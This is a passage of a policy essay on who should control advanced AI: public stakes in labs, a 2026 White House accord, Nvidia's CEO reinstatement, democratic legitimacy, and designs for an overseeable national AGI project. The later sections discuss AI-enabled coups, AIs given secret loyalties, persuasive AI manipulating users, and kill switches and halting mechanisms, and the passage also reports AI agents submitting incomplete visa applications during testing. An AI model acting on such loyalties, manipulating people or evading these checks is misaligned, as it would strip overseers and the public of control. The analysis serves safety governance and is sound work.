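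A common objection to public stakes in AI labs is that the government would lose money by regulating them. How much it would lose depends on the size of the stake. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and a strict safety rule would cut its value by a fifth. A government with a 5% stake would lose $10 billion, which is little compared with the roughly $7 trillion it spends each year. It already has a larger interest in the lab's success because it takes 21% of any profits in federal tax, so a small stake adds less to the conflict of interest than it appears to. Under Sanders's plan, the government would lose $100 billion on this one company, and several times as much if the rule covered the whole industry.

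Sanders wants to spread the wealth from AI more widely, but public ownership of voting shares would also concentrate power. The votes matter more than the money for the risk of a power grab. Half of a company's voting shares would normally be enough to block any director, and usually enough to choose them all. If officials cast those votes on the public's behalf, a later president could appoint loyal officials and use them to pick the heads of every large lab.

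### A separate fund without votes

Kalash proposes a way for the public to share the profits without giving politicians control. The government would get small stakes in companies that benefit from public computing power, contracts or energy support. These could be non-voting shares or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. A public fund would hold the stakes, separate from the ministry that regulates the companies or buys their AI. The fund would either have no board seats or fill them with independent people whose role was narrow and financial. It could pay for retraining and public computing power, for example, or eventually send money to citizens, as Alaska does with returns from a fund built on its oil revenue.

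Kalash thinks this separation is essential because a government can't credibly be a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once. He adds that companies might welcome a public stake as "political insurance", since giving up a few per cent of their shares could cost them less than strict regulation or a break-up. He would therefore forbid governments to exempt companies from competition or liability law in return for shares, or to rescue them automatically.

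The US Minerals Management Service had conflicting duties because it collected billions of dollars a year from offshore drilling companies and also inspected their rigs for safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the Interior Department divided these jobs among separate bodies. This reduced the conflict inside the agency, but the new bodies all still answered to the same secretary and therefore to the same president. A separate AI fund would need protection from the president too, since a minister managed to steer the vote of South Korea's pension fund even though the fund was supposed to invest for pensioners.

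Kalash's fund would have no votes for anyone to direct, which makes his plan much safer than ordinary public ownership. But it would do very little to stop a chief executive from seizing power, because a passive fund can't dismiss anyone and learns about secret models no sooner than other investors. His main concerns are legitimacy and sharing the wealth, so the plan doesn't fail on his own terms. One of his smaller suggestions, that governments ask the AI companies they support to place safety documents with a third party, might help more because it could give investigators evidence that the company couldn't delete.

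### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as "morally binding", which means the companies can break it without breaking the law.

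Five days later he set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton said the members had also agreed on a way to make sure companies carried out the accord.

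MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that Clayton wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat". He cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Officials told the company to help repair the systems its agents had affected. Clayton said cases like this were why the Force was considering whether companies should have to report incidents. Such a requirement would go further than the accord, but the Force can only recommend it.

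The Force puts officials with conflicting jobs in one group. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter names three vice chairs. Andrew Ferguson runs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating the labs. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, oversees research at the Pentagon, which buys the labs' models and has been fighting Anthropic in court. Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office and used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It makes sense for them to share information, but a lab that displeased Michael in a contract negotiation might reasonably worry about how Ferguson would treat it.

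The Force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report its findings to Trump and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times also quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who criticized the Force for lacking a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Mandatory reporting would make it easier for the government to expose a lab, but not the reverse. If only the president's appointees saw the reports, a president could learn about a dangerous new capability before anyone else in politics.

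In November the Justice Department created its own task force, which Novak describes in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. The task force's job is to protect American AI from foreign interference and fraud, so it is looking for threats from outside the partnership.

### Executives in public office

Governments need people who understand AI, and many of them work for AI companies. During the Second World War, the US Army made William Knudsen a lieutenant general so that he could organise weapons production. He had resigned as president of General Motors in 1940, more than a year before he joined the army.

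Recent appointees have often kept their private jobs. In June 2025 the army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the reserve, including the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir and OpenAI's chief product officer. They advise the army on technology and command no combat troops, though their appointment has caused some alarm. They would be more useful to a plotter as contacts than as officers, since they know both the people who build AI and the people who buy it for the armed forces.

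David Sacks had more influence as Trump's first AI adviser. The White House gave him ethics waivers that let him work on AI policy while staying at his venture capital firm. He has since left that post, but Hindustan Times lists him as an outside participant in the Super Intelligence Force.

Elon Musk's time in government shows that both sides can pass the refusal test without checking each other's abuses of power. In early 2025 he led an effort to cut federal agencies, including some that regulated his companies, while SpaceX held billions of dollars in government contracts. When he fell out with Trump that June, Trump threatened to cancel the contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts, but he changed his mind within hours. Each man could hurt the other and for a few days seemed eager to, but they were arguing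 over a budget bill and their own reputations, and neither threat would have punished an abuse of power. If they had stayed friends, neither would have had much reason to mention the other's conflicts of interest.

### How Nvidia's chief executive got his job back

In November 2026, Nvidia became the clearest example so far of a president helping to decide who runs a leading AI company. It designs the chips that nearly every frontier lab depends on, but it isn't a frontier lab, and its chief executive doesn't control an AI system that could run a government.

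Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after leading Nvidia for 33 years, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). He had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence and suspected Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. China denies the allegations about her, and Jensen Huang says he never gave her confidential information. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily.

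On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. On 20 November Trump said at a White House news conference that he would love to see Huang get a second chance (Mollman, 2026, *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny*). He repeated the appeal online two days later. On 23 November the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang.

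Nvidia said in its announcement, reprinted in Investing News Network's *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as President, CEO and Board Director*, that talks with Huang had satisfied the board about his candour and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had convinced the directors that he posed no national security risk. The company didn't name the officials, but Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the directors and persuaded them, and that Vice President JD Vance had taken part in the discussions. When asked whether he had promised that Huang wouldn't face prosecution, Trump replied, "I didn't use the word prosecuted." He said the board had done "what we wanted them to do".

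That remark, reported in PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress as lawmakers move forward* (2026), doesn't prove that Trump changed the outcome. He was claiming credit, so he had reason to exaggerate, and the board had commercial reasons to change its mind. Nolan reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) that the shares had fallen sharply the week before, that Musk and many other technology leaders had lobbied for Huang, and that the share price rose by about a third on the news. Still, the directors had known most of this when they rejected Huang's offer to return, whereas the government's assurance about national security was new.

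Members of both parties objected. Three Republican House committee chairmen said the decision did not settle their questions about chip smuggling, and Elizabeth Warren, who will soon chair the Senate Banking Committee, called it "reckless", according to WFTV's *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings*. Jamie Raskin, who is expected to lead the House Judiciary Committee, compared the situation to a corporate monarchy in which companies do as they like with the government and the president intervenes in their boardrooms, HuffPost Greece reports.

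House members questioned Huang in private on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Lawmakers said Teter contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Teter also told them Alice Huang had asked for a job at Nvidia while Jensen Huang was travelling in China with Trump. On 3 December Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. He said Trump had phoned him twice after he resigned, to ask about his family, and that he didn't believe Trump expected anything in return for helping him. He also said he hadn't known that Trump had a stake in Nvidia, as The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reported.

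There are signs of capture, commandeering and fusion in this case, but nobody has proved any of them. Democrats suspect capture. They are asking whether Nvidia got special treatment in the Megaspeed investigation after it reportedly told investigators that a senior Commerce Department official had allowed it to contact them. The department says he gave no such permission in advance. Trump's pressure on the directors resembles commandeering, though no report describes a threat. Fusion would require both men to gain by protecting each other. Huang got his job back with the president's help, and Trump got a rising stock market, but Huang denies any bargain.

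The result is clearer on the refusal test. Nvidia's board refused to take Huang back, but for less than a week. The public learned about the president's role mainly because he boasted about it, and a more discreet president could have made the same calls in private. Punishment is the most doubtful part. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump said, while investigations were still under way, that the attorney general knew of no evidence that Huang had broken the law. A federal prosecutor who found such evidence now would have to contradict the president.

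If Nvidia had been a frontier lab, the directors would have been deciding who controlled its most powerful models. A chief executive who owed the job to the president would find it harder to refuse the president's next request, even if the two had never discussed a favour.

### Better information and weaker motives

Partners usually know more about each other than outsiders do. An official who works with a lab every day is more likely to notice an abuse than an inspector who visits twice a year, but may be less willing to report it. The chance of exposing an abuse is the chance of noticing it multiplied by the chance of acting on it. Suppose an independent regulator would notice 40% of serious abuses and act on 90% of those:

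0.4 × 0.9 = 36%.

A partner that noticed 80% of abuses but acted on only 30% of those would expose 24% of all abuses. To match the regulator's 36%, it would have to act on at least 45% of the abuses it noticed. These figures are invented, but the example illustrates that closer access makes people safer only if the benefit of noticing more abuses outweighs any loss of motive to act on them.

A partnership can also help each side avoid its legal limits. Higdon argues in *The CEO and the Spy* that governments use contracts, subsidies and light regulation to get companies to do what the Constitution forbids the state to do directly, such as collecting people's data without a warrant. His article is a polemic, but the phone companies that helped the NSA after 2001, and that Congress later protected from lawsuits, are a good example of this. An AI lab that worked closely with the government might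 get the same protection, along with the right to classify its work. The partnership would then have the company's data and could keep its work secret as the state does, without the full legal restraints on either side.

In the Nvidia case, continued scrutiny came from outside the partnership. Journalists reported on the affair, Republican-led committees summoned Huang despite the president's support for him, and California's attorney general subpoenaed the company on 19 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). Elections can strengthen these outsiders. Novak expects technology executives to humour Trump less once Democrats can investigate them, because helping him could become bad for business.

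Outsiders could do all this partly because Nvidia was still an ordinary listed company. It had to tell investors who was in charge, and a state official could demand its documents. A partnership preserves some of the safeguards of private custody if the company stays open to such demands, but gives them up if it classifies the company's work or shields it from state law. It does not necessarily gain the safeguards of a public institution in return, such as Senate-confirmed officials and a budget that Congress controls.

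## Whether democratic legitimacy justifies public custody by itself

People who want a government to control AGI usually argue that elected officials are less likely than executives to abuse it. Many also believe that a government has the right to decide what happens to AGI and a company doesn't, even if the company would be safer. Ackerman relies on this belief when he calls nationalisation a sovereignty question that "the people must win".

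If evidence showed that a national project made a coup more likely, anyone who supported it only for safety would have to change their mind. The claim that the public has a right to control AGI could survive that evidence, just as defendants have a right to a trial even when the police are sure they are guilty.

The argument from rights has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI will settle matters that bind everyone.
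2. Nobody may settle such matters without authorisation from the people they bind.
3. A company can't get that authorisation.
4. Therefore a government must own AGI or have the final say over it.

Lazar and Pascal (2024) come close to stating the premises in *AGI and Democracy*. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alex Pascal advised Joe Biden's White House on AI and democracy. They argue that AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, and that a few people at a few companies are choosing to build it. They say a board of directors can't represent everyone whose life AGI would change.

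But they don't conclude that democratic legitimacy justifies public custody by itself. They want public oversight of the companies and a well-funded public developer working alongside them. They also ask whether democracies should build AGI at all, and point out that countries have held back human cloning. If the public has the right to decide, it could decide that nobody should have AGI.

### Objections to power that does no harm

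In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit explains why people might object even to a kind and careful ruler. He defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices as they please and you have no control over it. A slave with a gentle master may never be beaten but is still unfree, because the slave's treatment depends on the master's mood.

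Pettit's account of domination covers both private and state power. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argues that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it. A citizen who loses a political decision should be able to attribute the loss to bad luck rather than to a hostile will. On this view, a lab's chief executive with unchecked control of AGI dominates people however well she behaves, and so does an elected president whose AI army obeys only him.

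Lazar asks three questions of anyone with power over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and who gave them the right. His example in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The board's decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it exists because Facebook decided to create it. He concludes that it has no authority to govern, because authority has to come from the community through democratic procedures.

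The political theorist Chiara Cordelli starts with governments that hand their work to private firms. Critics of privatisation often point to bad results, and Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, notes that much of the criticism is ordinary policy analysis. Cordelli asks in *Privatization, Representation, and Accountability* whether legitimacy would still limit privatisation if privatisation improved results, and answers in *The Privatized State* that it would.

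Cordelli's argument depends on how much contractors have to decide for themselves. Prison officers, for example, act partly as judges, because no rulebook covers every case. As Herzog explains in *Is the privatization of state functions always, and only intrinsically, wrong?*, Cordelli then draws on Immanuel Kant to argue that public institutions can act on the will of all citizens together, whereas a contractor puts its own will in place of theirs. According to Stilz's *Book Review*, Cordelli calls the result a "regression to the state of nature" and wants constitutional limits on privatisation.

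In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes having more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that nothing about AI creates a demand for this kind of legitimation, that existing institutions already provide much of it, and that mass participation uses resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also thinks such participation would overlook some moral problems and wouldn't fix the injustices that prompted calls for it. He would instead make the officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight common arguments against democratising AI look plausible but rest on misconceptions.

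### Binding people and merely affecting them

The contraceptive pill and the shipping container changed billions of lives without a vote on whether to invent them, and most of us don't think their inventors needed one. The first premise therefore has to make the stronger claim that AGI will bind people, not just affect them.

Lazar explains well how software can bind people without orders. He imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world where most people spend most of their time and the software makes forbidden acts impossible. Nobody there can steal or send a banned message, so there is no law to obey or break. But the designers still govern, because they decide what everyone else can do. He thinks that if a private company ran Pre-Emptopolis for profit, its authority would be deeply suspect.

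A lab whose AI ran the courts, the benefits offices and the police would be in much the same position as those designers, but a lab whose AI designed new medicines would not. The first premise is therefore true of only some uses of AGI, and it supports public authority only over the uses that bind people.

Advocates of public custody can reply that building superintelligence binds everyone, because nobody can opt out of the danger if it goes wrong. I think this reply succeeds, at least if the danger is as large as many researchers say. But it shows that the public should decide whether anyone may build superintelligence, and a legislature can permit or forbid that without owning a lab.

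### A licence instead of a takeover

Governments often authorise private companies to do dangerous things. In the United States, companies own most nuclear power stations, but they need a licence to run them, which the government can revoke. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, says that ruling wisely and by the right procedures doesn't give anyone authority unless the political community has at least licensed them to rule. He doesn't say that the licence must go to a public body. Congress could pass a law that set conditions for building AGI, limited its uses and let a regulator close labs that broke the rules.

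*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that citizens help write the principles that guide an AI's behaviour, and that these principles apply to private systems as well as the government's.

Companies can't give themselves this kind of authority by consulting people. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit group asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the company's research showed public input could work, but says that neither such consultation nor openness about a company's principles amounts to democratic authorisation. Lazar and Pascal explain that a company that invites suggestions still chooses which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

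The third premise therefore fairly describes the United States in late 2026, where the labs operate mostly because nobody has forbidden them to, but it need not always be true of companies.

Cordelli's argument is the best objection to licensing. A licence, like a law on a national project, would leave many cases open, and the lab's managers would settle them by their own judgement rather than the public's. Frequent inspection and quick appeals would reduce this problem but not remove it. Herzog isn't convinced that private institutions always fail to carry out the will of all citizens, but she agrees that the argument adds something important.

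If Cordelli's argument rules out a licensed lab, it probably also rules out most plans for a national project, including Aschenbrenner's, because company staff would still make many of the decisions. Only full nationalisation would clearly avoid the objection.

### Authority in secret

Lazar also argues that power can't be legitimate if the public has no way to check that it was authorized. He imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and tells each one privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. He may really be a constable, but he can't prove it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give these people authority and failed.

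A secret AGI project would lack democratic legitimacy even if the president who ordered it had won a fair election. Voters can't authorise a programme they have never heard of, or withdraw their support from it, and the few members of Congress briefed on it can do little to make up for that.

Lazar thinks a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out who holds power, what rules apply to them and whether they are following those rules, but doesn't expect the government to publish everything. A national project could keep its models and security arrangements secret while publishing its legal limits, the names of its leaders and a way to challenge its decisions. A licensed private lab could do the same. If the lab did so and the government project didn't, the lab would have the better claim to legitimacy.

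The legal route to public custody also affects its democratic legitimacy. Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. A president who used this 1950 supply law to seize superintelligence would be relying on the consent of legislators who had never considered the question. A new law, debated in public, would fit an argument about popular sovereignty much better.

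### People who can't vote in American elections

If everyone bound by AGI has to authorise it, an American election can't provide that authority, because the United States has only about 4% of the world's population.

Countries often affect foreigners without asking them. A rise in American interest rates can hurt borrowers in Kenya, and few people think Kenyans should vote for the chair of the Federal Reserve. But a government with a large lead in superintelligence might be able to dictate another country's laws. That would be domination by Pettit's definition, even if the government never used its power.

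A government's claim to represent the public is much weaker abroad than at home, and a national project whose main purpose was military would use its AI largely on foreigners. This doesn't justify leaving AGI with a company, since Kenyans, for example, don't elect Anthropic's board either. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, claims that a partnership between the United States and its allies could be more legitimate than a project led by one state or by the large technology companies. Such a partnership would give more people a say, though most of the world would still have none.

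### A careful executive and a careless government

The argument from rights is hardest to defend when the people with the right to decide are also the more dangerous. Suppose there is only one AGI, and it belongs to a cautious and competent chief executive who has no wish to rule anybody. There is a 2% chance that she causes an accident that kills a million people. An elected government wants to take the AGI from her. The government acts openly and obeys the courts, but it is more careless than she is. Everyone knows both risks.

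If the government's risk is 3%, government control adds one percentage point, or 10,000 expected deaths. At 10% it adds 80,000, and at 50% it adds 480,000. Anyone who still prefers government control has to think democratic authorisation is worth that many lives.

None of the philosophers discusses this case, so the table applies their arguments to it. The table also includes Richard Arneson, who holds that a government's right to rule depends entirely on its results.

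| View | Government's risk is 3% | Government's risk is 10% | Government's risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arneson | Executive | Executive | Executive |
| Lazar | Probably the government | Depends on how much authorisation is worth | Executive, as an emergency measure |
| Pettit | Government, if citizens control it | Government, if citizens control it | Unclear, since the accident could also destroy people's freedom |
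| Cordelli | Government | Government | Government, or the executive as a temporary trustee |

Lazar accepts that a good enough end can justify power that nobody authorised, but only when nothing less objectionable would work. Even then, he says, the people under that power have a complaint. He also thinks people would have good reason to overthrow a wise and benign dictator just because he is a dictator.

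Pettit wants institutions that produce as much freedom as possible, rather than treating freedom as a rule that nobody may ever break, so an accident that led to military rule would count heavily against the government even on his theory. Cordelli's book also discusses what private actors should do once they are governing. The executive might therefore have a duty to look after the AGI only until she could help create a public body fit to take it over. This extends Cordelli's theory, and Cordelli might reject the extension.

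She would resist treating the question only as a comparison of accident rates. Maffettone, in *The Privatized State, Output Legitimacy, and Market Structure*, quotes her warning against thinking of government as merely "a provider of particular goods and services". Sean Donahue gives another reason to care about more than results. According to Stone's summary of Donahue's paper on rule by AI, handing government to the most competent would deny a people the chance to achieve something morally good together. I find this persuasive when the government's risk is 3%, but much less so when it is 50%.

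The example leaves out the most sensible choice if everyone knows that the executive is safer, which is for the legislature to license her for two years and keep the right to dismiss her. The public would then have both the lower risk and the authority. A choice between legitimacy and safety arises only if the legislature won't offer a licence or the executive won't accept one.

The example also assumes that everyone knows the risks. In practice, the executive's own company would produce much of the evidence about them, and many reckless people believe they are the careful ones. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund gives a useful reply to anyone who claims power on the grounds of expertise: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

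### When the disaster is a dictatorship

The balance changes if the danger is a power grab rather than an accident, because a power grab could end self-government permanently. People who value self-government therefore have their own reason to take the risk seriously.

Suppose that a future of full self-government is worth 100, and that leaving AGI with an executive nobody chose reduces this to 90. A dictatorship is worth nothing. The government has a 10% chance of turning into one and the executive has a 2% chance, so the expected values are

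government: 0.90 × 100 = 90

executive: 0.98 × 90 ≈ 88.

In this calculation, which uses invented numbers, government control is slightly better than control by a lab executive. But if the government's risk of destroying self-government rises above about 12%, the executive is better, even though the calculation values only self-government. Someone who thought unelected control was much worse would set a higher threshold, but there would always be one. So the right to self-government can't justify public custody without an estimate of how likely each side is to destroy it.

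Lazar raises a similar worry in *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*. He says the dangers of AI give people a reason to centralise authority, which might prevent the worst outcomes while badly damaging liberal democratic values. He favours spreading power out, partly through AI agents that advocate for their users.

### Whom the public trusts

American polls show strong support for regulating AI, but that doesn't mean the public supports government ownership. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

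The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, addressed control more directly. Its survey of US adults, published in October 2025, asked who should determine the development of expert-level and superhuman AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places for both, ahead of technology companies in fourth.

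People also seem to want companies to be able to refuse the government. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 adults that Morning Consult conducted for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. Someone can consistently want regulators to restrain the labs and the labs to restrain the Pentagon.

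Trust in the government and in technology companies depends partly on politics. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively", based on a survey of US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. This is probably because a Republican had become president. In a 2026 Fox News poll, *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, voters overall feared big technology companies more than big government, but very conservative voters feared the government more by 11 points. The headline of another Fox News poll was that voters wanted to go slow on AI but didn't know who should steer.

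Support for oversight also depends on how the question describes it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by a group that supports regulation. In most questions, respondents had to choose between a policy and the strongest objection to it. Across the different descriptions of oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%.

Even a perfectly worded poll couldn't authorise anyone to control AGI, because survey answers bind nobody and respondents can't dismiss whoever the poll favours. A chief executive with 80% approval would still have no right to govern, and an unpopular law remains valid until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. Polls are more useful as evidence of what voters might authorise if a legislature put a definite proposal to them, including who would run the project and how the public could end it.

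## Designs for a government project that can be checked

Before authorising a national AGI project, voters and legislators would need to know who appoints and dismisses its head, who can inspect it, who can stop it and who else has comparable AI. If the president alone holds these powers and controls any comparable AI, the project lacks the outside checks that critics want to keep.

Five published plans deal with at least some of this. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists about how the United States could build superintelligence without China stealing it. They focus mainly on security, and their chapter on oversight is mostly questions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should run AGI development, but explains how to make it less dangerous if it does. Forethought would rather avoid a single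 project, but its study of AI-enabled coups sets conditions for one in case it happens.

The other two plans involve foreign governments. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The philosopher William MacAskill would share control more widely. His plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty based on Intelsat, the organisation that many governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

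| Plan | Who appoints and removes its head | Who can see inside | Who can stop it | Who else has comparable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Harris | Left open, with the Department of Energy probably supervising | Overseers who talk directly to researchers | Left open, though someone must be able to | Probably nobody in the US |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Head not specified; the president picks a board and the Senate confirms it | The board, a special inspector general and a risk team | Technical staff briefly, the board, or the president | Nobody in the US |
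| Forethought | Not specified, but no official may have too much power alone | Legislators from all major parties, courts, auditors and ideally allies | Several officials, with a possible court veto over military AI | Several companies, or at least trusted outsiders |
| Belfield | The US government has the last word | Allies and companies, through consultation | The US government; allies can only withdraw | Nobody in the alliance once remaining projects join |
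| MacAskill | Members choose the company that builds the AI | Not spelled out, though founding countries host the data centres | The leaders of every founding country | Nobody outside the project, at least for a time |

### Choosing the overseers

The plans are weakest on who chooses the project's head. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history, but they don't propose a way to appoint or dismiss that person. Most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, so Harris and Harris would leave the technical work to companies and have officials oversee that work, security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

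Hastings-Woodhouse focuses on the board that would oversee the project's managers. She borrows its membership rules from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created to watch over the nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Unlike the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations, hers would have legal power to stop the project from training a larger model or using it internally.

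These rules make it hard to fill the board with cronies, but they don't prevent a president from dismissing members for how they vote. In June 2025 Donald Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse also uses as a model. An AGI board would need protection from dismissal that the courts would enforce.

Harris and Harris propose that overseers speak to engineers directly and constantly, and that engineers have a duty to report problems. Dozens of researchers and officials had complained to them that some labs let only their policy staff and executives talk to the government, which then hears a filtered account. Harris and Harris would also forbid anyone to use a highly persuasive AI alone, in case it talked them into something harmful.

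Hastings-Woodhouse adds a formal dissent process in which a colleague can argue the case for an employee who wants to stay anonymous. Forethought would have auditors examine the training data, the code and the record of changes to it, because someone who gave the AI a secret loyalty might leave traces there. It would also give trusted outsiders as much access to the AI's strategic abilities as the head of state and the project's executives have.

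### A safe model in the wrong hands

Hastings-Woodhouse's board would judge whether a model was technically safe. She gives it no say in how the AI is used, partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful. She says in a footnote that concentration of power is beyond the scope of her paper.

Limiting the board to technical safety leaves a large gap. Suppose the project builds a model that passes every safety test and reliably does what the president wants, and the president tells it to plan the arrest of opposition leaders. The board would have no clear grounds to object, because the model hasn't escaped anyone's control.

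She does list an "internal coup" among the crises the project should prepare for, and suggests it might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. But neither would help much if the president was behind the coup, or if the armed forces relied on the project's AI.

Congress could fix this while keeping her design. Under her plan, two-thirds of the board, or a similar majority, would have to approve each major step, including any decision to connect a model to new systems or data. The law could require the board to ask, when it votes, whom the model obeys and what it would refuse to do.

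Forethought has already suggested some of the rules. Government AI would have to obey the law and could not serve a party's interests, and nobody could command enough military AI to stage a coup. One way to limit command is to give many junior officers a small group of machines each, so that a general would still need their cooperation. Another is to let large groups of machines act together only after several officials approve. Forethought also considers banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens, so that human soldiers would have to deal with any uprising.

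Someone would still have to interpret these rules in unclear cases. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people might have had intentions they never disclosed. If it defers to a committee, the committee could use it to take over. If it relies on its own reading, it might accept a loophole that no reasonable person would. Forethought has no complete solution, and recommends putting a huge effort into testing the rules against strange cases before anyone relies on them.

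### Stopping the project from inside and outside

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. More senior people would have to approve keeping the run stopped, and the board would make the final decision. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line.

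This would work well against an accident that managers were too hurried to notice, but less well against managers who wanted the dangerous result, because they would choose the designated colleague.

Allies are harder for a president to replace. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and puts the allied project first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race with adversaries, and resistance to misuse, which includes using AI to erode democracy. The allied project comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. He ranks the national project last on resistance to misuse, behind private companies, because it would concentrate so much power in one government.

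These are his own judgements, and he says that experts have reached no consensus. In favour of the allied project, he argues that several countries would debate it publicly and that partners would demand evidence before agreeing to anything risky. But he expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting the others, who could protest or leave. The data centres would be in the United States, guarded by American agencies, so allies who left could not take the computers with them.

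They could stop sending new chips and chipmaking equipment, but the chips already in use would keep working, perhaps for long enough if AI was speeding up the project's research.

MacAskill's proposal would give allies more power than just the right to leave the project. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

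The voting rules protect the allies less than they seem to. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whom it may be loyal to, would need two-thirds of the votes. In his summary, MacAskill also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, so any four of the nine could block a major decision, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

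Without it, the other eight founders could all vote against a major decision and lose. They would have only 15% between them, and later members could buy another 23%, more than enough to take the American share past two-thirds. Companies could also buy some of that 23%, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and only the remaining shares counted, the American share of the vote would be

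52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%,

which is enough to make every major decision alone. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. Still, the example illustrates how easily a veto can disappear between a plan's summary and its legal text.

He only tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, and has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI will only modestly speed up its own development, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI behave as intended. He also worries that the project would be bureaucratic, that its form of government is so unusual, and that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private labs would.

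That last worry arises because MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly for at least a short time, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. The project's members would check one another, but nobody outside it would have comparable AI.

### What happens if the project ignores its charter

Hadshar and Davidson's objection applies to all these designs. A project might obey its charter while it is weak, then ignore the charter once its AI makes it enormously powerful. A better-written charter doesn't solve this, because the project could ignore that one too.

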